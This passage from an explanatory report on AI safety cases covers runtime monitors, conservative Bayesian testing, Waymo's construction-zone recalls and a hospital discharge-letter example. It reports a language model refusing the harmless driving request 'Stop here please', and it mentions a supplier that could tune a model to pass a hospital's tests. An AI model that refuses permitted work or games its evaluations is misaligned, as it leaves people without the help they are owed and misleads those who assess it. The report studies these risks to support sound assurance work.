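Littlewood and Strigini also calculated the chance that a system will keep running without a failure if engineers know only how long it has done so already. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 10,000, but only a 9% chance of lasting another 100,000.

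Engineers usually know something besides the test results, such as how carefully a team checked the design. Bayesian inference combines such earlier beliefs with test results, but it normally needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could justify that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with those beliefs.

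Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a program has no faults and will never fail. If it does have faults, nobody knows how often it fails. The program runs cleanly for 10,000 hours. Let u be the chance that a faulty program would have done the same. Its chance of lasting 110,000 hours is then u^11, so the probability that the next 100,000 hours are clean is:

(0.95 + 0.05 × u^11) / (0.95 + 0.05 × u)

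This is lowest when u is about 0.78. A program that failed more often would probably have failed in the test, and one that failed less often would be more likely to survive the next period. Even this minimum is 96%, compared with 9% for engineers who know only the test result.

Most of that 96% comes from the assessor's belief before testing, which already guaranteed at least 95%. If the assessor had started out only 50% confident that the program had no faults, the result would have been about 60%.

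Engineers can extend such a claim in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a new aircraft system does not need evidence for its whole service life at the start. If the first year involves 100,000 hours of use, 10,000 test hours without failure may be enough, and a failure-free first year then supports a claim about a larger fleet in the second. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar work on self-driving vehicles, where each stage of deployment depends on a cautious prediction about a limited period ahead. The first users face a higher risk, and every stage relies on future use resembling past use.

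The harder problem for machine learning is justifying the initial belief. In aviation, that belief comes from a detailed understanding of the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. Nobody could claim to be 95% confident that a large language model never makes a mistake. A single failure in testing would disprove the claim. Salako and Muhammad note that, in the simple version of the method above, such a failure also reduces the guaranteed probability of further failure-free operation to zero.

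An assessor can instead give probabilities for ranges of failure rates, but this may require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad compared this approach with a conventional Bayesian analysis for a claim that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. The conventional analysis started by assuming that every failure rate is equally likely, and supporting the claim took 4,602 tests without a failure. They then split the failure rates into three ranges, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. They kept the total probability of each range but assumed the worst case within it, and the number of tests rose to 46,861. Much of the apparent strength of a conventional Bayesian analysis may therefore come from unjustified details of its starting assumption.

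The method can also allow for doubts about whether the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao considered assessors with a 5% suspicion that results are positively correlated. As the system passed more tests without a failure, the assessors' guaranteed confidence rose, then fell towards zero. Even a good system should have failed once or twice after enough tests, so a very long run without a failure starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the marking is wrong. Early results suggested that this effect is much smaller if the assessors also allow for the possibility that the software has no faults.

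*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a self-driving vehicle that moves to new conditions. In its example, difficult situations make up 14% of the old conditions and 9% of the new ones. The assessor starts with 80% confidence in the vehicle. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, confidence rises to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 89.9%, and more of these would add almost nothing. A hospital that moves its software from Ward 7 to another ward could count some of its earlier tests, but it would still need new ones, especially if the new ward's patients take more medicines.

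## Checks during operation and changes after release

Tests before release can support only modest claims about rare failures, and those claims hold only while people use the system as they did in testing. To rely less on the model, engineers can add a runtime monitor, a component outside the model that checks its outputs or effects and can intervene. The safety case then also needs claims about the monitor. After release, engineers have to check whether the conditions behind each claim still hold.

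### Two ways to add AI to a working system

Winther and Fredriksen, who prefer safe use of AI to safe AI, describe two designs for adding AI to a system that already works. One example is a chemical reactor in which a conventional controller adjusts the heating. In the first design, the plant also has an independent safety function that shuts off the heat if the reactor gets too hot. Nuclear plants have similar systems.

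The engineers keep both and add an AI controller and a monitor. In every control cycle, the monitor looks at the state of the reactor and decides whether the AI or the old controller will run the next cycle. The safety case needs three claims:

- The safety function shuts off the heat reliably enough.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function, for example by changing its temperature limit.
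- The new arrangement does not trigger the safety function too often.

The plant already has evidence for the first claim, and Winther and Fredriksen say that only the second needs new safety evidence. Extra shutdowns can also affect safety, although Winther and Fredriksen treat them as a reliability problem. Suppose the safety function fails once in every 1,000 times it is triggered. If the old controller triggered it once a year and the AI triggers it once a month, the reactor would overheat about once in 83 years instead of about once in 1,000.

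In the second design there is no separate safety function, because the old controller itself keeps the reactor safe. The monitor must now return control to it in time. Winther and Fredriksen list three claims for this design:

- The monitor detects when the system is outside set bounds and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
- The old controller can then keep the system safe.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

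This design depends on how quickly the system can change. If a reactor is 20 degrees below its limit and warms by 2 degrees a minute, there are ten minutes for the handover. A car at 30 mph, by contrast, travels 13 metres in one second.

A monitor can check either the AI's outputs or their effects on the system. Checking outputs catches errors earlier, but the monitor may reject a good decision because it differs from what a conventional controller would do. Checking the system's state gives the AI more freedom but leaves less time to hand control over.

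On Ward 7, a monitor has plenty of time to catch a wrong dose in a draft, because it harms nobody until the letter leaves the ward. The equivalent of the old controller is a doctor who writes the letter by hand. If the hospital cuts staff because the software saves time, there may be no doctor free to do this, and the second claim would then fail even though the software has not changed.

### How much credit a monitor earns

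Suppose a stop-sign detector misses 1 sign in 1,000, and a monitor with its own camera misses 1 in 100. If the misses are independent, both miss the same sign once in 100,000 signs, so adding the monitor reduces the system's missed signs by a factor of 100.

But low sun could blind both cameras at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If a share *s* of the detector's misses have a cause that also defeats the monitor, the rate at which both miss a sign is:

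0.001 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.01)

With a share of 5%, this is 0.001 × 0.0595, or about 1 in 17,000. The last column of the table shows the result for a monitor 100 times better.

| Detector's misses with a shared cause | Both miss, if the monitor misses 1 in 100 | Both miss, if the monitor misses 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 5% | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
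| 20% | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The better monitor hardly helps once 5% of the misses have a shared cause. The carmaker would gain more from a monitor that works differently, such as one that looks up stop signs on a detailed map. Low sun does not affect this monitor, although its map will lack a sign that went up last week.

For the safety case, the carmaker therefore needs the monitor's miss rate on signs that the detector misses, rather than on ordinary signs. By the zero-failure bound, the carmaker can claim a rate below 1% if the monitor catches all of about 300 detector misses. If the detector misses one sign in 1,000, collecting that many misses takes about 300,000 signs. Engineers can produce misses faster by adding artificial glare to images, but then they have to show that artificial glare affects the monitor the way real glare does.

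False alarms also count against a monitor. One that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks will interrupt the driving about every 17 minutes. If the car brakes each time, the unnecessary braking is a new hazard.

### When the monitor is also AI

Simple monitors work best when the hazard is easy to measure. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could stay in its lane by following a cable in the road, which would take only a few lines of basic code. That might suit a bus on a fixed route, but most roads don't have one.

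Bloomfield and Rushby note that a monitor for a self-driving car often needs AI even to perceive other vehicles. They propose layers of protection in which a simpler or different monitor checks each monitor that uses AI, and the last layer uses conventional engineering. The safety case can then give each AI component full credit for working correctly, no credit, or something in between. The less credit it gives them, the more evidence it needs about the other layers.

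On Ward 7, a short program could compare each drug and dose in the letter with the electronic medication chart. A second language model could check the free text, such as the account of why a medicine was stopped, and the doctor would check everything. Relying on the short program doesn't require trusting any AI. The safety argument should give little weight to the second model's checks until the hospital has tested it on errors the first model actually made, particularly if both models come from the same supplier.

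All three checks still rely on the same chart. If a consultant changes a dose in conversation and nobody updates the chart, the program, the second model and a doctor who did not hear the conversation will all approve the old dose. A fourth check against the chart would not help, but asking the patient might.

### Detecting that the conditions no longer hold

A system can detect that it has left its stated conditions by measuring them directly, as when a car measures the light level, or by looking them up, as in a weather forecast or a list of planned road closures. It can also use a statistical check that flags inputs unlike the training data. Such a check might flag a photograph from a broken camera, but it could easily miss a child's medication chart in a system meant only for adults.

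Detecting a hazard is only useful if the system then responds correctly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a fault in that response. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross, but only slow down instead of stopping. According to an NHTSA notice, Waymo updated its maps and tightened its weather limits while it worked on a permanent fix. Weather limits can keep a car away from a flood, so its reaction to the water matters less.

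The right response also depends on where the system operates. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure is a train that comes to a halt. A car that halts in a freeway lane may cause a crash, so its safety case needs evidence that the car can reach a safer place before it stops.

### Measuring drift and purpose creep

Conditions can also change too slowly for any single input to look wrong, which is called drift. On Ward 7, the patients might change, a new guideline might change what a correct letter says, or the doctors might change how they check.

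Counting errors in signed letters is a slow way to notice that doctors have become less careful. If the ward is exactly at its limit for serious dose errors, its 1,050 letters a year will contain about two. Even if that number tripled, the hospital could need many months to distinguish the rise from bad luck.

The hospital could get an earlier warning that doctors are catching fewer errors by planting some in the drafts. If it planted 20 a month, a fall in the catch rate from three-quarters to a quarter would mean doctors caught 5 instead of 15. The software would have to correct every planted error before the letter left the ward, and someone would have to test that it did.

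Changes in the patients are even easier to measure, because the hospital can count patients without having to find the model's errors. In the earlier example, the model made far more dose errors for patients on more than ten medicines, who accounted for a third of the ward's letters. The overall error rate would pass the hospital's limit if their share rose to about 37%, which would take only 37 more such patients a year.

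The monitor's interventions are harder to interpret. If it intervenes more often, the model may have got worse or the work may have become harder. If it intervenes less often, the model may have improved, or the monitor may have stopped working.

Purpose creep can leave all these figures unchanged. Suppose the hospital pharmacy starts dispensing medicines from the drafts before a doctor has signed them, because this gets patients home sooner. The model receives the same inputs and makes the same errors, but the doctor now checks for them only after the medicines have been dispensed. Records of who opens each draft would reveal this, as would a visit to the pharmacy.

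### Which parts of the argument a change reopens

Some changes affect one item of evidence, while others affect the hazard list and everything that depends on it.

| Change on Ward 7 | What the hospital must argue again | What may still stand |
|---|---|---|
| **Retraining:** the supplier updates the model | Error rates in drafts, and how many of the new model's errors the checks catch | The purpose and most of the hazard list |
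| **New users:** temporary doctors sign letters | How many errors they catch, and how they might misuse the software | Error rates in drafts for the same patients |
| **New tool:** the software can book follow-up appointments | The hazard list, because a mistake can now take effect before a doctor signs | Tests of the letters, if the drafting has not changed |
| **Wider purpose:** the software also drafts letters for children | The purpose, hazards, limits on errors, monitors and tests | Evidence about adults, for adults only |

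Retraining matters less in Winther and Fredriksen's designs because their safety claims are about the safety function, the monitor and the old controller, and should hold whatever the AI does. The AI can even keep learning during operation. The safety claim for the reactor's shutoff also holds after retraining, provided that the new version does not trigger it more often. On Ward 7, however, safety depends on how many of the model's errors the doctors catch. They catch three-quarters of the current model's errors, and a new version's errors might be fewer but harder to spot. If the doctors caught only half, the limit on drafts with a serious dose error would have to tighten from 1 in 125 to 1 in 250.

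A dynamic safety case is meant to track changes after release by attaching measurements, version numbers and thresholds to individual claims. When a measurement crosses its threshold or a component changes, software marks the claim, and every claim that rests on it, for review. For the goal about wrong doses, the hospital might record the model's version, the share of patients on more than ten medicines and the share of planted errors that are caught. If 38% of patients were on more than ten medicines and that exceeded the threshold, the software would mark the goal for review even if no one had reported an error.

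The method works only for changes that someone thought to measure. If the hospital never considered that the pharmacy might use unsigned drafts, no threshold would cover that use. The hospital also has to know about a change, which is difficult when suppliers update general-purpose models without notice. A maker that can predict a change may be able to agree on the tests with a regulator in advance, as some medical device makers do.

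### Waymo's freeway closures

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. A year later, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they kept driving into construction zones.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described 13 cases that spring in which its cars entered construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A simple collision monitor might not have stopped the cars, because nothing blocked the gaps between the cones.

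Waymo's internal safety committee met the day after each group of incidents, so its field monitoring was quick. Waymo stopped freeway driving again in May. In June it released software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car near them. It also gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

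According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo reported eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. A Waymo also tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted the company's permit. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the entries had recurred after corrective action.

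The restriction is strong evidence that the June changes had not controlled this hazard, but it does not show that they had no effect. Comparing the 13 entries before the changes with the 11 after them would require knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period.

The dates show a common cause, since at least 15 of the 24 entries come from just three days when several cars running similar software made the same kind of mistake. Thousands of cars in a fleet therefore don't make mistakes independently, as thousands of separate drivers would. If one Waymo mishandles a closure, every other Waymo that passes it may do the same.

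Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn entries, but this is weak evidence that the entries were harmless. Even if the entries were independent, the zero-failure bound is compatible with a collision in up to 24% of entries.

Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in every city, although California's order applied only in that state. It then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles and kept them off freeways as an interim remedy. The pause removes the hazard while it lasts and does not depend on the cars detecting anything, but it provides no evidence that they can handle a closure.

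The safety argument for city streets can still hold after a failure on freeways, but only if the fault does not affect both. A second recall on the same day concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer before its view of the officer was blocked. NHTSA is also investigating whether an earlier software update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of those violations came after Waymo said it had released the update. A reviewer of the city-street argument should therefore ask how Waymo tests its fixes.

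The best evidence in Waymo's favour is its crash record over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. Waymo reports that its cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were also in 95% fewer crashes per mile that caused serious injury or death. The company adjusted the human figures for unreported injury crashes and for where in each city its cars drive.

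The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently examined about 50 million miles of Waymo driving from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two Austin results cover different years and kinds of crash, so they do not contradict each other, but a safety case for a new city should not assume that the overall average applies there.

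Neither result provides much information about freeway construction zones. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets because the company had driven too few freeway miles to compare statistically. Crash counts also leave out cases where a car drives past construction workers without hitting anyone.

The figures also combine many versions of the software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent and that researchers often combine versions when they study safety technology. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring the overall effect on road safety, but an average over past versions cannot show that the next one is safe. Waymo says it uses its safety case and related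 checks to decide whether a release is safe enough, then uses the crash record to test that process afterwards.

The DMV will keep its restriction until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closures they encounter, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 different closures without entering any. Waymo is still driving on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect some of this evidence without relying on the software to keep construction workers safe.

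## Using a general-purpose model for one purpose

Waymo writes its own driving software, so after a failure it can look for the cause, change the software and decide when to release the new version. A hospital that pays for access to a large language model can do none of this. Another company built the model for general use, might not disclose the training data, and can replace the model without asking the hospital.

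### A model built by someone else

Carmakers are used to following a machine learning component from data collection to final testing. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out that a carmaker that buys a language model controls neither its data nor its training and sees few technical details. They also cite a 2023 finding that further training, even on harmless-looking data, can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

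*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews audits of AI systems built from several companies' parts. It similarly concludes that companies that build on a model are poorly equipped to examine the problems they inherit unless rules specify what information suppliers must pass on.

A model can also become unavailable. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* reports that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew both models from everyone. Staff on a ward that relied on either model would have had to write the letters themselves or switch to a model they had never tested.

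Medical device makers must follow special procedures when they use "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP), which is software whose development they cannot inspect. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (2021) recommends the same treatment for machine learning models and proposes guidelines on the data that suppliers should pass on. A device maker can follow most of these procedures only if the supplier cooperates.

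### Safety elements out of context

Suppliers of car chips face the same problem, because they design a chip before they know which cars will use it. The car industry addresses this with the "safety element out of context", a component whose safety the supplier assures under assumed conditions of use. ISO explains the idea in a guidance part of ISO 26262, its standard on the safety of electronics in road vehicles.

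*Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), by the testing and certification company Intertek, describes the steps. The supplier makes assumptions about which hazards the component could contribute to, derives safety requirements from them and tests the component against those requirements. It then writes a safety manual stating what it guarantees about the component and what the carmaker must guarantee. For example, the supplier might guarantee that a chip reports a memory fault within 10 milliseconds, assuming the car can switch to a backup within another 50 milliseconds.

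The carmaker still has to test the whole vehicle. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chip maker's safety documentation, requires the integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption behind the supplier's safety argument. If one is false, the argument no longer applies. In Intertek's experience, most integration problems come from broken assumptions and few from technical failures.

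McDermid and colleagues doubt that the approach saves much work. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might use the motor in several layouts, such as one on every wheel, one on each rear wheel, or a single one on the rear axle. The layout affects the hazards. If a motor on one rear wheel cuts out, the other may pull the car to one side, whereas losing a single axle motor only removes the drive. McDermid and colleagues found it harder to analyse every possible layout than one actual car.

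Their objection is stronger for language models. The motor has a few layouts and one job, and engineers can specify how much force it should produce. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about AI in policing, notes that general-purpose AI has no settled standard of correctness for its open-ended outputs. A supplier cannot guarantee correct output without a definition of "correct", so it could realistically offer guarantees only for specific tasks, such as copying a list of medicines from a chart into a letter.

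### What a supplier would have to declare

*CUBICS* (2026) shows what such a guarantee might look like. It proposes a contract for each machine learning component, with assumptions about the context and guarantees about how the component fails in each situation. Both are expressed as "opinions", which are estimates that include a measure of their uncertainty. The integrator then weights the guarantees by how often each situation occurs.

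In the earlier example, the model made far more dose errors for patients on more than ten medicines. If the supplier had declared separate error rates for these patients and everyone else, each ward could have predicted its overall rate from its own mix of patients. The ward would still have needed a trial to confirm that the supplier's rates applied to its notes and charts.

A safety manual for the ward's model would need at least the following:

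- The exact version of the model, how long it will stay available, and how much notice the supplier will give of any change, including changes to the filters or hidden instructions around it.
- The assumed conditions of use, such as the tasks, languages, settings and length of the notes, and whether a person checks the output.
- Failure rates for each named task, broken down by the conditions that affect them, with the number of tests behind each rate.
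- Known kinds of failure, such as inventing text or refusing harmless requests.
- Enough about the training data to show whether it included the hospital's test cases.

Most of this would take a supplier little work. Measuring failure rates would take more, because the supplier would have to repeat the hospital's testing for each task. It might do so for a few large markets, such as medical notes, and leave everyone else to do their own testing.

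Information also has to flow back to the supplier. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *An end to end view of AI safety* calls for high-quality data to run both up and down the supply chain. If Ward 7 discovers that the model drops allergies from long notes, the supplier and other hospitals using the same model need to know.

### The BIG Argument

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a structure for combining evidence about a model with evidence about its use. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The structure has four kinds of argument:

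| Argument | What it has to settle | On Ward 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ethics** | Whether the benefits and risks fall fairly on the people affected | Doctors save time, while patients bear the risk of a wrong letter |
| **System safety** | Whether the whole system controls its hazards, inside and outside its intended conditions | The hazard list, the doctors' checks and the block on children's letters |
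| **Purpose-specific model** | Whether the model meets the safety requirements for this task | Tests of drafts |
| **General-purpose model** | Whether any of the model's capabilities could cause unacceptable outcomes | The supplier's evaluations and safeguards |

The ethics argument depends on one or more system arguments, each of which depends on an argument about a model. The model argument may be purpose-specific or general-purpose, and a purpose-specific argument can draw on a general-purpose one.

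The ethics argument considers who bears the risk and who benefits, which the hospital's error limits do not cover. Habli and colleagues would not accept a system in which some people bear risk but get no benefit. On Ward 7, patients on many medicines face most of the dose errors, while the doctors save time. The hospital could have the doctors use some of that time to go through those patients' medicines with them.

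Habli and colleagues also want engineers to be able to trace each technical choice back to a hazard. One of their examples is a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden large change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can harm the patient. The model recommended such a change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers penalised sudden changes during training, changed the information the model used and retrained it, which cut the figure to 8%, still well above the clinicians' rate. They could reduce the hazard by changing the model itself. A hospital using a closed language model usually cannot do this, so it has to choose a different model or add checks around the one it has.

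Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, apply the BIG Argument to cases where an organisation integrates a closed general-purpose model into a safety-critical system. Their examples include clinical assistants and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions. They warn that the way developers build these models can be too complex for established assurance methods, which assume a specific context. They look for methods in general-purpose AI safety research that could help.

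*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* shows how difficult it is in practice to use a general-purpose model for one purpose. Feakins and colleagues tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken requests into driving commands, by giving 30 requests to each of four language models in a laboratory set-up. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that it could not assist with that request.

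Developers train models to refuse some requests because this makes chatbots safer, but the same behaviour is a hazard in a car. If a supplier reported that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests, the carmaker would still need to know how often it refuses harmless ones.

Delay was another problem. GPT-5.2 took an average of 3.1 seconds to turn speech into a command, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 40 metres. The longest delay, with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, was 105 seconds. All four models are now old, and 30 requests are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, but Feakins and colleagues wanted only to show that they can. The researchers drew up a safety argument for the system and marked several of its goals as incomplete, partly because it was unclear how a safety monitor would work.

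### Which supplier evidence a hospital can use

Some facts about a model are the same for every customer. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) makes this point about security. Assumptions about how a supplier created a model can carry over from one product to another if their justification is up to date, but their impact depends on the product. The same division works for safety evidence:

| Supplier's evidence | What the hospital can use it for | What it cannot show |
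|---|---|---|
| Version record | Tying each test result to one model | Whether a new version behaves differently on letters |
| Description of training data | Spotting gaps, such as few British drug names | How often those gaps cause errors |
| Benchmark scores | Choosing which models to test | The error rate in drafts |
| Known failures | Adding hazards to the list | How often they occur with the ward's notes |
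| Tests of refusals and jailbreaks | Deciding what to test with the hospital's own software | Whether a patient's notes could trigger a refusal |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Judging who should have direct access to the model | Whether a letter is correct |

The last column is long because, as Wang and colleagues note, many harms arise only from the combination of a model and its application. Supplier evidence is therefore most useful early on, when the hospital chooses a model and lists hazards. The hospital needs its own tests to support claims about how often something goes wrong on the ward.

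### An omitted allergy and an invented dose

Hospitals are already trying out AI-drafted discharge summaries. Hospital + Healthcare's *NHS hospital pilots AI in discharge summaries* (2025) describes a tool at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London that extracts diagnoses and test results from medical records. A medical expert responsible for the patient reviews each summary in full.

Early results are encouraging. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study in which AI-generated summaries were rated more accurate and complete and were less likely to contain potentially harmful errors or omissions. Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* covers a trial in which physicians supervised the drafts. One summary was first rated as likely moderate harm, but independent reviewers later decided it posed no risk,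 and nobody reported severe harm.

These results suggest that a model could plausibly match the ward's doctors. They do not show how often the hazards on Ward 7's list would occur, and a record without severe harm is weak evidence unless it covers many summaries.

Suppose the hospital first considers the risk that a letter omits an allergy, which might lead the family doctor to prescribe penicillin to a patient who reacts badly to it. All numbers that follow are illustrative. Each year, 210 of the ward's 1,050 patients (one in five) have a drug allergy. The hospital decides that signed letters may omit the allergy for at most 1 in 1,000 of these patients, or about one letter every five years.

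The simplest protection is to have a short conventional program, rather than the model, copy the allergy field from the patient's record into the letter. But suppose that for one in ten of these patients the allergy appears only in the notes, perhaps as "came out in a rash after amoxicillin". If the program never fails, the hospital can tolerate an omission in 1 in 100 signed letters for those one in ten patients.

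An omission is hard for a doctor to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. Under the ward's purpose statement, doctors should compare every medicine with the chart, but the statement does not mention allergies, so the hospital should add them. If doctors then catch half of the omissions in a trial, the drafts can omit the allergy for at most 1 in 50 of these patients. Showing with 95% confidence that the drafts meet this limit takes 149 drafts without an omission.

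The ward sees only 21 such patients a year, so it would need seven years of records. It could add cases from other wards, but would have to argue that their doctors write about allergies in much the same way.

The trial of the doctors' check adds more uncertainty. If the hospital planted 40 omissions and doctors caught 20, their true catch rate could easily be as low as a third. The limit on drafts would then tighten to 1 in 67, and the hospital would need about 200 clean tests.

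The other hazard is that the model invents a dose. If a chart says only "paracetamol as required", the model might add a plausible dose that nobody prescribed. This can be a serious dose error, so it falls under the existing limit of 1 in 125 drafts, which is tested on 373 random drafts. A program that compares the letter with the chart will find no dose in the chart to compare, so it should flag any dose that has no source in the record.

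Doctors can also make a good draft worse. GovInsider's *Pushing AI to the front of house in healthcare* reports on research at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, where AI alone diagnosed patients with up to 90% accuracy but physicians using AI reached 76%. Diagnosis differs from checking a letter, but the result suggests that people sometimes overrule a correct answer. The trial on Ward 7 should therefore count the errors doctors introduce as well as those they catch.

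The hospital's argument might now look like this:

- Goal 1: The software is acceptably safe for drafting discharge letters on Ward 7.
  - Context: The purpose statement and one named version of the model.
  - Assumption: The hazard list is complete.
  - Goal 2: Signed letters omit a known drug allergy for no more than 1 in 1,000 patients who have one.
    - Solution: Tests of the program that copies the allergy field.
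    - Solution: Drafts for 149 patients whose allergy appears only in the notes, with no omissions.
    - Solution: A trial in which doctors caught half of the planted omissions.
  - Goal 3: No more than 1 in 500 signed letters contain a serious dose error.
    - Solution: Drafts for 373 randomly chosen patients, with no serious dose errors.
    - Solution: A trial in which doctors caught three-quarters of such errors.
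  - Goal 4: The model on the ward is the version that the hospital tested.
    - Solution: The supplier's written commitment to keep that version unchanged.
    - Solution: Weekly results from a fixed set of test drafts.

The full case would cover the other hazards, such as missed appointments. Goal 4 has the weakest support because the hospital cannot inspect the supplier's computers, and a weekly test would catch only a change that affected the test drafts.

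### Testing again after each change

Goals 2 and 3 need 522 drafts. At ten minutes a draft, a pharmacist would take 87 hours to check them. If the supplier released a new version every three months and withdrew the old one, the checking would take 348 hours a year.

That may be more time than the software saves. In the Stanford pilot, physicians felt that each AI draft saved them over ten minutes, but Digital Watch reports an estimate from electronic records of about three minutes at best. On Ward 7, three minutes a letter comes to 52.5 hours a year, less than one round of tests takes. Physicians in the pilot also reported lower burnout, which is a separate benefit. But the testing would be hard to justify for a single ward, so the hospital would have to share the work among many wards or insist on a version that stays the same for years.

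The pharmacist could save time on later rounds by writing down the correct medicines, doses and allergies for each test patient, so that a program could check each new version's output against them. The hospital should add new test patients each time and hide the answers from the supplier, who could otherwise adjust the model to pass.

The hospital can also run a new version of the model in what *CUBICS* calls shadow mode, where it works on live cases without affecting them. The new version would draft a letter for each patient, but the doctor would see only the old version's draft. This tests the new version on current cases before anyone relies on it.

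Frequent changes also weaken the statistical evidence. A version slightly worse than the limit has about a 5% chance of passing a test for dose errors. If ten such versions were tested in succession, each on a new set of patients, the chance that at least one would pass is 40%.

### Singapore's assurance pilot

Some public bodies have begun to organise tests of whole applications. In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications came from ten industries and included a coding assistant, an airport chatbot and a tool for screening job candidates. Twelve of the 17 applications served users inside an organisation. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the results.

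The testers mostly built test data for the particular use, and many added deliberate attacks or simulated unusual cases. They rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. No organisation had the right test data at the start. The testers also recommended checking the steps inside an application, because a test of the final output may not show where an error began. On Ward 7, for example, if the output omits a patient's allergy, the software may not have retrieved the relevant note, or the model may have failed to use it, and each fault needs a different repair.

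One of the applications resembles the ward's. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) covers a tool at Changi General Hospital that summarises reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples and recommends follow-up based on US guidelines. The consulting firm SoftServe tested whether the summaries were accurate, clinically safe and consistent with the guidelines. Lessons from the testing included attaching the source text to each fact, to make human review easier, and sending cases with low confidence scores to a person. A confidence score helps only if it is lower for wrong answers, so the hospital would have to test whether it is.

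Most testers relied on human reviewers or on a second language model as a judge. Many participants found model judges useful but risky. The hospital can allow for a judge's misses by testing more drafts, as it can for a pharmacist's. If the judge misses one serious dose error in five, the hospital would need 467 clean drafts instead of 373, and a machine can read the extra drafts cheaply. But a pharmacist would first have to measure the judge's miss rate on real errors of the same kind.

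The pilot's purpose was to collect good practice, so its main findings are about how firms test, not how often the applications fail or whether testing made them safer. A safety case should come before release, but 16 of the 17 applications were already live, though seven of those were in a trial version or had a limited group of users.

According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), Singapore has continued the work with a permanent programme, opened in July 2025, to connect organisations with testers.

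### NIST's ARIA programme

In a programme called ARIA, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has compared different ways of testing the same application. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around dietary needs or plan journeys. These harmless tasks stood in for serious ones, so a plot twist, for example, represented private or dangerous information.

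NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, with red teams who tried to break the rules, and with ordinary users. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
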